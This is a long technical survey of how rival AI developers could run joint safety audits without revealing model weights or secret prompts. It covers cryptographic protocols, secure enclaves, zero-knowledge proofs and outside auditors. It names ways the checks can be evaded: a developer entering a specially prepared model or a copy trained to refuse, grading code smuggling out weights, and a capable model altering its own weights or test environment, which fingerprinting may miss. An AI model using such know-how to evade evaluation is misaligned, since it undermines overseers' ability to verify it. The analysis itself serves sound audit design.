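The remaining operations in a language model, which are not sums of products, require a lot of communication relative to their number. After a matrix product, the model typically applies an activation function to each result. One common function, GeLU, is almost 0 for inputs below −4 and almost equal to the input above 3. PUMA approximates it between those points with two polynomials. For each value, the three parties must make three secret comparisons, evaluate both polynomials, and combine the results without learning which range the value was in.

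Attention, the step in which a model computes how much each earlier token matters, requires exponentials. PUMA approximates the exponential of a negative number x as (1 + x/32)^32, which takes five squarings. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one.

With a dealer, comparisons need few messages, but the dealer must send a lot of data. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes a two-server system that uses function secret sharing. The servers add a random mask to a secret value and reveal the sum. Each server then applies a key from the dealer to that sum and gets a share of the answer to a question such as whether the original value was below 3. Like a Beaver triple, each key can be used only once.

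Ma and colleagues tested this on BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters. For a text of 128 tokens, the servers exchanged 0.89 gigabytes and used up 13.7 gigabytes of keys. Nonlinear and related steps accounted for 45% of the traffic, down from 54% in SIGMA, the older system that Ma and colleagues built on.

The measured traffic for BERT-base is about 7 megabytes per token. The model has 12 layers of 768 units, so counting ten outputs per unit and 8 bytes per output from each server gives only 1.5 megabytes. The estimate of 131 megabytes for the trillion-parameter model is therefore probably several times too low as well.

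Longer texts also require more communication per token, because attention compares each token with many others. When Ma and colleagues made the text 16 times as long, from 32 to 512 tokens, the traffic grew 35-fold. The prompts in the audit are twice as long as the 512-token text.

Delay is a smaller problem for an audit than for a chatbot. Suppose each of the 100 layers takes 100 exchanges that must happen one after another, for a total of 10,000. Ma and colleagues assume a delay of 0.5 milliseconds per exchange in a local network and 4 milliseconds over a longer distance, which would add 5 or 40 seconds. The developers can process all 10,000 prompts in the same exchanges, so this delay occurs only once if the test just measures how well the model predicts a fixed text. If the model has to write answers of 1,000 tokens, the developers must repeat the exchanges for each token. At 4 milliseconds,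 that adds about 11 hours in total for all the prompts.

### Hiding the choice of experts

Many large models use a mixture of experts instead of a dense network. Each layer contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a small routing network picks one or a few of them for each token. An ordinary server saves work by skipping the others. This saving is hard to keep under MPC because the choice of expert depends on the prompt.

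Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecMoE*, explain that a server learns something about each token if it sees which expert's weights the computation uses. In the audit, A could run likely prompts through its own model and compare the experts they activate with those it saw used. The simple remedy is to run all the experts and select the right result in secret, but then the secure computation is as large as for a dense model.

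SecMoE selects the expert first. The client and the server jointly produce an encrypted list with a 1 for the chosen expert and a 0 for each of the others. The server multiplies each expert's weights by the corresponding encrypted number and adds the results. The sum is an encrypted copy of the chosen expert's weights, and the server doesn't know which expert it is. The two parties then need to run only that expert.

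In tests against the best earlier protocols, this cut communication by a factor of 1.8 to 7.1 and made inference 1.3 to 3.8 times as fast. The server still has to do multiplications with every expert's weights, so its local work grows with the number of experts. The secrecy relies on lattice encryption and holds only if both parties follow the protocol.

Even systems that encrypt everything can leak the routing through the amount of work they send to each expert. *CipherGenome* (2026) describes encrypted inference on a 15.1-billion-parameter model of DNA sequences. Padding each layer reduced an observer's ability to infer the routing to nearly chance level. The design treats the weights as public, which A would not accept unless it ran the servers itself.

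### Measured systems

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) surveys 62 systems that run language models and similar networks on hidden inputs. The largest model any of them ran with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion dense parameters, a record set in 2024. The running example is 77 times as large.

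The table lists systems of different designs, with figures from the survey and from the papers on the two newest. SIGMA and FuseFSS use two servers and a dealer. BumbleBee (2025) combines homomorphic encryption with secret sharing between two parties. Themis, an open-source system by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), uses only fully homomorphic encryption (FHE).

| System | Parameters | Parties | Setting | Time | Traffic |
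|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | 7 billion | 3 | 20 Gbit/s local network | 164 s per new token | 2.1 GB |
| SIGMA (2024) | 13 billion | 2 and a dealer | GPUs, without preparation | 38 s per pass | 19 GB, plus 419 GB of keys |
| BumbleBee (2025) | 7 billion | 2 | CPUs | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB |
| FuseFSS (2026) | 0.34 billion | 2 and a dealer | GPUs, without preparation | 3.0 s per 128 tokens | 2.4 GB, plus 37 GB of keys |
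| Themis (2026) | 8 billion | client and server | one H100 GPU | 366 s per 128 tokens | encrypted input and result only |

The rows do not form a ranking. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of systems in their survey and found only one with directly comparable published results. For example, Dong and colleagues report about five minutes for one token with PUMA, while the 164 seconds in the table are the extra time for a second token.

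None of these systems offers unconditional secrecy as tested. PUMA comes closest, because its secret sharing and multiplications would be unconditionally secure with truly random masks and private lines. FuseFSS and SIGMA depend on the secrecy of compressed keys, and BumbleBee and Themis depend on the hardness of lattice problems. These systems also protect only against passive corruption, as do 55 of the 62 systems in the survey. Four of the 62 withstand active cheating, including Mosformer, a three-party system from 2025.

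Homomorphic encryption reduces how much the developers must communicate but requires more computation. Fan and colleagues needed 366 seconds to read 128 tokens with Llama 3, which is 4.5 times as fast as an earlier design on the same hardware. Generating text is slower. *Cachemir* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports less than 100 seconds per new token for the same model, and its method saves work by keeping encrypted intermediate results from earlier tokens. NEXUS, another homomorphic system in the survey, takes 52 seconds per token when it handles 32 requests together, but about 28 minutes per token when it handles only one. An audit with 10,000 prompts can easily fill batches of 32.

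Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public and protect only the prompt. This would be less of a problem in the audit than it sounds, because A would run the server and already knows its own weights.

More seriously, almost all of these systems change the model. Of the 62 systems, 40 approximate some of its operations and 14 alter its architecture, while only 7 compute it exactly. Themis uses polynomials that are accurate only within a limited range, which its designers set by running ordinary text through the model. They add safety margins but acknowledge that the ranges may not hold for every input. Safety tests often include strange text, such as random-looking strings meant to make a model ignore its rules. If such a prompt pushes a value out of range, the score may reflect the polynomial's error instead of the model's behaviour. Before the audit, A could run a large set of odd prompts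 through both the original model and the approximated one and publish how often their answers differ.

### Private benchmarks

Most of these systems were designed for customers who want to hide their questions from a chatbot company. A few projects have tackled something closer to the audit. An early one used Microsoft's *EzPC*, which turns ordinary machine-learning code into MPC protocols. Researchers at Stanford had a model with 7 million parameters that detects lung diseases in X-rays, and the Indian research centre CARING had 500 labelled images from patients. The two groups measured the model's accuracy without showing each other the model or the images. Each image took 15 minutes, about 3,000 times as long as without protection. The whole test took five days and cost less than $100.

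In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) used EzPC to build a platform for testing language models. A model's owner asks to take a private test and must agree with the test's owner on how to run it. They can trust the model's owner with the test, the test's owner with the model, or a third party with both. If they trust nobody, they can use a secure enclave or MPC. The platform gives the participants certificates for an encrypted connection and publishes only the score.

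Rajore and colleagues used SIGMA for the MPC option, running it on two machines, each with an H100 GPU, connected at 24 gigabits per second. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 5,153 text samples.

| | Trusted third party | MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Time per sample | 0.053 s | 12.3 s |
| Total time | 4.6 minutes | 17.6 hours |
| Total traffic | 25.5 GB | 199,000 GB |

MPC took about 230 times as long and needed 7,800 times as much traffic. A test that runs overnight is acceptable for most audits, and this test used a real benchmark and a model a thousand times as large as the one in the X-ray study. The machines exchanged 38.6 gigabytes per sample. If half went in each direction, the transfer alone took more than six seconds, or about half of the total time per sample.

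TRUCE's MPC option hides the weights but not the architecture, and it relies on both owners following the protocol. A model owner could therefore cheat to get a better score.

*PrivaDE* deals with cheating, but for much smaller models. Wong, Torkamani and colleagues (2026), in *PrivaDE*, consider a company that wants to buy training data and a seller who won't show the data before being paid. The two compute a score that estimates how much the data would improve the company's model. Their protocol withstands active cheating by either side, and they make it affordable with several shortcuts:

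- The company trains a smaller copy of its model and uses the copy in the protocol.
- It splits the copy into three blocks and reveals the middle one to the seller, so that the expensive cryptography covers only the first and last.
- The seller picks a small subset of its data to represent the rest. It commits to all the data first, and the company then challenges it on randomly chosen items. For each of these, the seller must prove, without revealing the item, that the subset contains something similar.
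- The company proves that it has run the model correctly, and the seller checks only a sample of the steps.

With these shortcuts, the online part takes at most 15 minutes for models with millions of parameters, and 45 seconds for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The secrecy is computational, and the protocol leaks some information by design.

The first two shortcuts would be hard to accept in a safety audit. A smaller copy may refuse a request that the original would answer, and A could train the copy to refuse more often. A would also have to show its rival a third of the copy's blocks. The random challenges are more useful, because B could use something similar to prove that its hidden prompts meet an agreed standard, such as staying close to a published set of examples. That would limit how many trick questions B could include.

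Protection against active cheating must also cover the inputs. In *Holding Secrets Accountable*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) point out that parties may change their inputs before an audit, by accident or on purpose, so that the audit no longer concerns the model that made the original predictions. Checking a model's fingerprint within MPC would catch this, but an ordinary hash function would have to be run on every secret-shared weight. Their check is up to 10,000 times as fast as the alternatives they tested. Their framework gives each customer a short receipt with every answer, and a later audit verifies the model and its training data against that receipt. The times and traffic in the two tables do not include such a check.

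### The full audit at measured prices

TRUCE's result is a suitable starting point for estimating how much communication the running example requires, because it comes from an actual benchmark. The timing runs used 100-token samples. If all samples were that long, Llama 2 needed about 0.39 gigabytes per token.

The trillion-parameter model, with 100 layers of 16,384 units, has 12.5 times as many outputs as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32 layers of 4,096. If traffic grows in proportion to outputs, the larger model requires 4.8 gigabytes of traffic per token, or 48 petabytes for 10 million tokens. Das and colleagues fitted a curve to SIGMA's measurements, and their projections imply that traffic grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the number of parameters, which gives about 105 petabytes. Sending 48 to 105 petabytes would take three to seven months over TRUCE's connection,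 or one to two days over a hundred such connections in parallel.

These figures are rough. Das and colleagues list only 12 gigabytes per pass for SIGMA at the lower end of its large models, about a third of what Rajore and colleagues measured per sample. But the estimate leaves out the extra attention work for prompts of 1,000 tokens, the keys from the dealer and any protection against cheating. The keys alone are a major obstacle, since they take up more than 20 times as much space as the messages in the projections by Das and colleagues.

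No theorem requires this traffic. TRUCE's secrecy is computational, so the developers could use FHE and send little more than the encrypted prompts. Three developers who insist on perfect or statistical security must send about 4 terabytes to bring A's model into the computation. The estimate is roughly 12,000 to 26,000 times as large. The theorem about individual gates raises the minimum only if they also choose a gate-by-gate protocol. With one message exchange per output, the theorem then requires 41 terabytes, about a thousandth of the estimate.

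Sending so little under FHE takes a lot of computing time. Themis takes 2.9 seconds per input token for 8 billion parameters. If the work grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a trillion-parameter model would take about six minutes per token, and 10 million tokens would take 113 years on one H100. Ten thousand H100s would finish in about four days if the work divides evenly among them. That would be expensive but possible for a large developer, and enough for tests that only measure how well the model predicts a fixed text. Writing 10 million tokens of answers at Cachemir's speed would take the same 10,000 GPUs up to five months.

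## 2024 to 2026: evaluations in secure hardware and by exchanged access

Under MPC and FHE, the audit needs a lot of traffic or computing time because no machine may have access to both the model and the prompts. Developers can avoid nearly all of this overhead if they all trust some machine or person with both. In August 2026, Google announced that two outside institutes had tested one of its commercial models against secret prompts in a secure enclave, which the machine's operator cannot look into. Rivals have also tested each other's models by giving each other access, and six American companies are due to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

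### How an enclave evaluation works

Trask and colleagues start from two ways a computer's operator can cheat its users. The operator can read their data, or run a different program from the one they asked for and send back a false result. An enclave counters the first with encrypted memory and the second with attestation, a signed report on the software it is running.

Both depend on the chip's manufacturer, which burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys this key when the enclave stops.

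Suppose A owns the machine and B wants to know whether it can safely upload its prompts. Each part of the attestation report prevents a particular trick.

| Part of the report | What A could do without it |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint of each layer of software | Run a program that copies out the prompts |
| Random number that B has just chosen | Show an old report from before A changed the software |
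| Public key created inside the enclave | Show a genuine report but have B encrypt the prompts for another machine |
| Signature with the chip's key | Invent the whole report |

B also has to know which program each fingerprint belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore want programmers to build every layer from public source code so that anyone who repeats the process gets exactly the same file. B can then rebuild the software and compare fingerprints, or leave this to someone it trusts. The lowest layers, inside the processor, are closed, so B has to trust the manufacturer. But these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard for A to use them against B in particular.

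The chip takes the fingerprints while the software loads, so the software must also prevent later changes. Otherwise, after B has checked the report, an administrator could log in and edit the code. Enclaves therefore run an operating system without keyboard, screen or remote login. Unless the software keeps measuring itself, the fingerprint does not change when something in memory changes after loading. This casts doubt on the speculation by Trask and colleagues in *Double Blind Evals* that if a very capable model tried to alter its own weights or test environment, the fingerprint would no longer match and the enclave would halt.

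With PySyft, OpenMined's software for such evaluations, the audit would go as follows:

1. A prepares its weights and the code that runs them, and B prepares its prompts and grading code.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other privileges.
3. A and B each request an attestation report and check it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the prompts to test the code on.
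5. They upload the real code, weights and prompts over connections that only the enclave can decrypt.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends C the score, and the developers shut it down.

Step 6 is awkward if the code contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues observe that even a secret architecture consists of elementary operations that are not secret, such as adding two tables of numbers. A can therefore black out parts of its code, and the enclave guarantees that those parts call only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. B can hide parts of its grading code in the same way.

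However, the list does not protect A from what B's code may put into the official result. If hidden grading code could return a file of any length, it could copy A's weights into the file using only permitted arithmetic. The developers therefore need visible code at the end that reduces the result to a number between 0 and 10,000.

### Why the communication bounds do not apply

The lower bounds concern parties who may not see each other's secrets. In an enclave audit, A and B send their secrets to a fourth party, the enclave, which has access to everything. It takes the place of the incorruptible person in the definition of security, so nobody needs shares, masks or messages for each multiplication. A uploads 2 terabytes, B uploads 20 megabytes, and C receives two bytes. Without the enclave, perfect or statistical security would require A's two lines to carry a total of about 4 terabytes.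 If the enclave is in A's own data centre, the weights never leave it, and the developers send each other about as little as they would without secrecy.

An enclave also runs the model at close to normal speed. Reading 10 million tokens with a dense trillion-parameter model takes roughly 14 hours on one H100 that reaches 40% of its theoretical speed, or about half an hour on 32 of them. FHE would take some 70,000 times as many GPU-hours, by the estimate based on Themis. The enclave can check that A has entered the right model by computing the weights' fingerprint, which takes minutes because it holds the weights in readable form. It can also run a simulated computer for an agent at nearly full speed, although requests to the real internet would still leak information, as they would under MPC.

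The developers give up unconditional secrecy because the uploads travel under ordinary encryption. Anyone who records the uploads and later breaks the encryption will have both the model and the prompts. If A hosts the enclave, it can keep B's encrypted prompts for decades, as it could under FHE.

Secure hardware has to withstand attack only while the audit is running. The temporary keys no longer exist afterwards, so a flaw that researchers find in 2036 should not expose an audit from 2026. Secret shares are worse in this respect because they never expire.

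### A rehearsal with public data

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test that OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Neither organisation risked anything valuable, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology data set, stood in for the institute's secret tests. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100.

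A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the model and the data, then submitted it with rules on how the enclave could use the real ones. Both organisations reviewed and approved the code. They could check every action in a shared log, and only the researcher received the results.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. The participants spent only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that waiting for the computers to transfer the files, run the model and return the results. They found the technical details overwhelming and asked for something as simple as the padlock that browsers show for a secure website.

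Half an hour is a low estimate of the human effort, because nobody in this test had secrets to lose. When the same approach was used with real secrets two years later, the main bottleneck was again human work, in this case legal agreements and code review.

### The Gemini evaluations of 2026

Google DeepMind announced the first evaluations with real secrets on both sides on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluator could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models.

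Two institutes tested it separately. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, which covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The prompt writers had signed non-disclosure agreements, and even most members of the benchmark's working groups had not seen the prompts. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore specifically.

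| | 2024 test | 2026 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (secret weights) |
| Tests | 5 rows of CAMEL-bio (public) | Secret prompts from MLCommons and Singapore |
| Cloud | Microsoft | Google |
| Processor | AMD | Intel |
| GPU | NVIDIA H100 | NVIDIA H100 |
| Attestation service | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |

The technical report by Trask and colleagues gives neither scores nor the number of prompts, so outsiders can learn that the procedure works but not how safe the model is. The report's figure for computing overhead, below 5%, comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post and was not measured in these evaluations. Even ten times that overhead would be far below the factor of 230 that Rajore and colleagues measured for MPC.

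AVERI's staff received a score and also decrypted and read the model's answers. This revealed little, because anyone can buy answers from a commercial model. Google would have more reason to object if the model were unreleased.

Other fields have begun to use the same kind of hardware. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that medical AI models can now run on patient data in Google's cloud without exposing the data or the models' code.

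### What a rival would have to trust

An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude. In the Gemini evaluations, the cloud company also owned the model, and the safeguards had gaps that only trust in Google could fill:

- Google could not rebuild its model from open-source components without a large engineering effort, so the evaluators could not inspect all of the code or restrict it to the agreed list of operations. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.
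- Google publishes the fingerprints and the source code of the operating system, and outsiders have validated how Google builds it. But the build needs Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can repeat it and compare the result.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

The last gap seems the most serious for a rival. A dishonest Google could in principle have approved a false report without help from Intel or NVIDIA. AVERI had little reason to suspect this, since Google would have risked its reputation to see a few prompts. If OpenAI supplied the prompts, Google would have more motive to cheat, and OpenAI would have more reason to suspect it.

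None of these gaps seems fundamental, and Trask and colleagues intend to work on them. Rivals could use a cloud that neither of them owns, and each could verify the manufacturer's signature for itself. A truly neutral cloud is harder to find, because the largest cloud companies either build leading models or own shares in companies that do.

A and B would still have to trust the manufacturer. This is a small step for A, whose model already runs on some manufacturer's chips. B takes the larger risk if A has the machine in its own building. Researchers have published weaknesses in several generations of secure hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting of more than 100 specialists, states that current enclaves typically give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. It recommends enclosures that prevent tampering or at least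 record it. It considers attestation alone insufficient against a government that controls the data centre, and suggests also measuring the machines from outside, for example through their power consumption.

Model size is another obstacle. The Gemini enclave had a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A's 2-terabyte model would fill the memory of 25 such GPUs, leaving none to run it. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current enclaves as typically unsuitable for models of several terabytes.

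GPUs running a model together also have to exchange data, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of these exchanges could reveal proprietary information about the model. Prompts may also be at risk, because in a mixture-of-experts model whose experts sit on different GPUs, an operator who counts the encrypted messages might work out which experts each prompt activates. SecMoE had to hide the same pattern under MPC. Remedies such as padding the traffic would reduce the enclave's speed advantage.

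### How rivals have tested each other

In the best-known test between rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety evaluations on each other's released models in the summer of 2025, and both published their findings that August. Each company sent its prompts through the other's API, without special hardware or cryptography, and relaxed some of the external safeguards on its own models so that the tests could run.

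Such an exchange takes about as much communication as the audit without secrecy. The owner keeps its weights and reveals only the model's behaviour, most of which any paying customer could see. But the tester reveals its prompts in plain text to the competitor most able to use them. Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), whom Trask and colleagues cite, found that training on test questions inflates scores more in larger models, so the tester loses more as models get larger.

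The arrangement was fair because each company gave the other the same access. It also suited models that were already on sale and tests that did not need to stay secret. A developer would hesitate to give a rival the same access to an unreleased model, because the rival would learn how far ahead the developer was.

The loss figures that the two companies published in November 2026 required no such access, but nobody can compare them directly.

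### Proving a score

If only the weights have to stay secret, A can prove its score without an enclave by using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A first publishes a fingerprint of its model, so that it can't later switch to a model trained on B's prompts. B then reveals the prompts, and A runs the model on its own servers. A publishes the score with a proof that the fingerprinted model achieved it on those prompts.

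The communication bounds depend on hiding the prompts from A, so they do not apply here. With suitable proof systems, A sends far less data than its model contains.

Proof systems save work by replacing many checks with one random check. Suppose a layer of the model receives the values 3 and 4 and has two outputs. The first has weights 2 and 1, the second has weights 3 and 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 7. The correct outputs are 3 and 1, but A claims 3 and 2. After A fixes its claim, the checker picks two random multipliers, say 2 and 3, and uses them to combine the two outputs into one.

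| | Correct calculation | A's claim |
|---|---|---|
| First output × 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Second output × 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Sum modulo 7 | 2 | 5 |

The checker can find the correct sum without computing either output. It combines the weights with the same multipliers, which gives 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13 and 2 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 17, or 6 and 3 modulo 7. It then multiplies these by the inputs and adds the results, which gives 6 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 30, or 2 modulo 7. A's claim gives 5, so it is false. This false claim would pass only if the second multiplier were 0, which has a one in seven chance here and about a one in 2^64 chance with 64-bit numbers. The method saves computation because the checker can reuse one combined row of weights to check the layer's outputs for millions of tokens.

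In a zero-knowledge proof, the checker must not see the weights, so A combines them itself and uses further cryptography to prove that it used the weights with the published fingerprint. This takes a lot of computation. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, such proofs have historically taken many orders of magnitude more computation than running the model, but researchers have narrowed the gap in the last two years. The report describes real-time proofs for the largest models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

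An audit does not need real-time proofs, and comparing models on a newly written text seems an especially suitable use. Instead of publishing losses on their own data, OpenAI and Anthropic could each publish a fingerprint of their model, wait for someone to release a new text, and prove the model's loss on it. Losses expressed per character would be comparable, and neither company would have to show its private text. The text would have to be new because the models may have trained on older public texts.

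In the audit with a public pool of a million prompts, A enters a table of grades and could make them up. A proof could prevent this too, by showing that the grades came from the fingerprinted model. It would have to cover a billion tokens, 100 times as many as in the original audit, but A and B would still exchange only a few megabytes for the score itself.

A proof about the tested model doesn't show that customers use the same model. Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype of "provable inference", a way of signing answers so that others can trace them to a specific set of weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* also describes a simpler check, in which someone runs the same inputs again and compares the answers. A model doesn't always give identical answers, partly because GPUs that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different sums. One speaker presented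 a prototype that deals with this problem. Repeating the computation requires the weights, so between rivals an enclave or a trusted person would have to do it.

### Outside auditors as the trusted party

The oldest solution is to let someone trustworthy see everything. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have set themselves a deadline of 31 December 2026 to hire such people as external safety auditors, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

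Each company will have its own auditor. An auditor who sees only company A's model can run A's tests, but a joint audit with company B needs someone whom both companies will trust with their secrets.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worry that reviewers working inside their companies might carry secrets to a rival. Ideas under discussion included banning reviewers from working at two laboratories at once and having the laboratory's staff watch them. A ban would make leaks less likely, but it would also exclude the people best placed to compare rival models.

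The companies also wanted a say in what reviewers publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the company should leave reviewers' main findings unedited, and OpenAI took a similar position within days. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies sought strict control over publication until at least 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

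Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve entire reports and said it usually cuts confidential details and lets reviewers disclose any large cuts. Reuters saw one contract stating that laboratories already using it let review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent.

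This dispute hardly arises with an enclave or MPC, because the developers agree on the output before anyone sees a result. A human auditor decides what is worth reporting after seeing the secrets, and the most important finding may be one that nobody planned to look for. Some secrecy is then legitimate, but an owner who can cut trade secrets can also cut embarrassing results by calling them trade secrets. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government website, members of an international network of evaluators ask evaluators to publish enough for readers to understand and trust the results. Redactions make this harder, even when evaluators disclose that a company made them.

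*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes AVERI's scale of assurance, which rises from limited to very high as auditors get more access and assess more. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy at OpenAI. Such backgrounds are common because few people outside AI companies know enough about their models. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

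A government can also be the trusted party. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) discusses an American framework that reportedly includes a 30-day review, during which submitted models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of all access. Even the company's own employees would have limited access. A government that held several companies' models could test them all on the same secret prompts. But foreign intelligence services would want to steal the collected weights, and developers from other countries would be unlikely to contribute theirs.

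### Hardware, people or cryptography

Secure hardware is the obvious choice when the list of prompts is fixed and the model fits into the available enclaves. It runs at nearly full speed, lets both sides hide parts of their code, and, unlike an auditor, retains none of the secrets afterwards. Google's evaluations show that a large company will put a commercial model into an enclave. Rivals would need a neutral host and independent attestation, which require engineering and negotiation but no new science.

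Human auditors are better than enclaves or MPC when nobody can write the test in advance. An auditor inside the company can follow up a strange result, question staff about it, and check that the tested model is the one on sale. An enclave can check only what its owners put into it. If A enters a specially prepared model, neither enclaves nor MPC will reveal what A's other servers are running, but an auditor with access to those servers might notice the difference.

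The case for cryptography is strongest where the developers have no manufacturer or auditor they both trust. A Chinese developer may not want to trust American chips with its weights, and an American developer may refuse Chinese chips for the same reason. Cryptography is also the best choice for small calculations, such as adding up incident counts or ranking losses, for which MPC adds almost no overhead. Only unconditional protocols would still protect the most dangerous prompts if someone broke today's encryption in twenty years.

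Developers could combine these methods by running MPC on three servers, each inside an enclave from a different manufacturer, so that an attacker would have to break two enclaves to learn anything. The traffic would then return to the tens of petabytes estimated for MPC, or at best to the terabytes that unconditional secrecy requires.

The new auditors could operate such servers. An auditor paid by A could run one, an auditor paid by B another, and a public institute the third. The two auditors' clients have opposite interests, as the buyer and the growers did in the Danish sugar-beet auction. None of the three operators would see weights or prompts in readable form, so the companies would have less reason to fear an auditor who also works for a rival.
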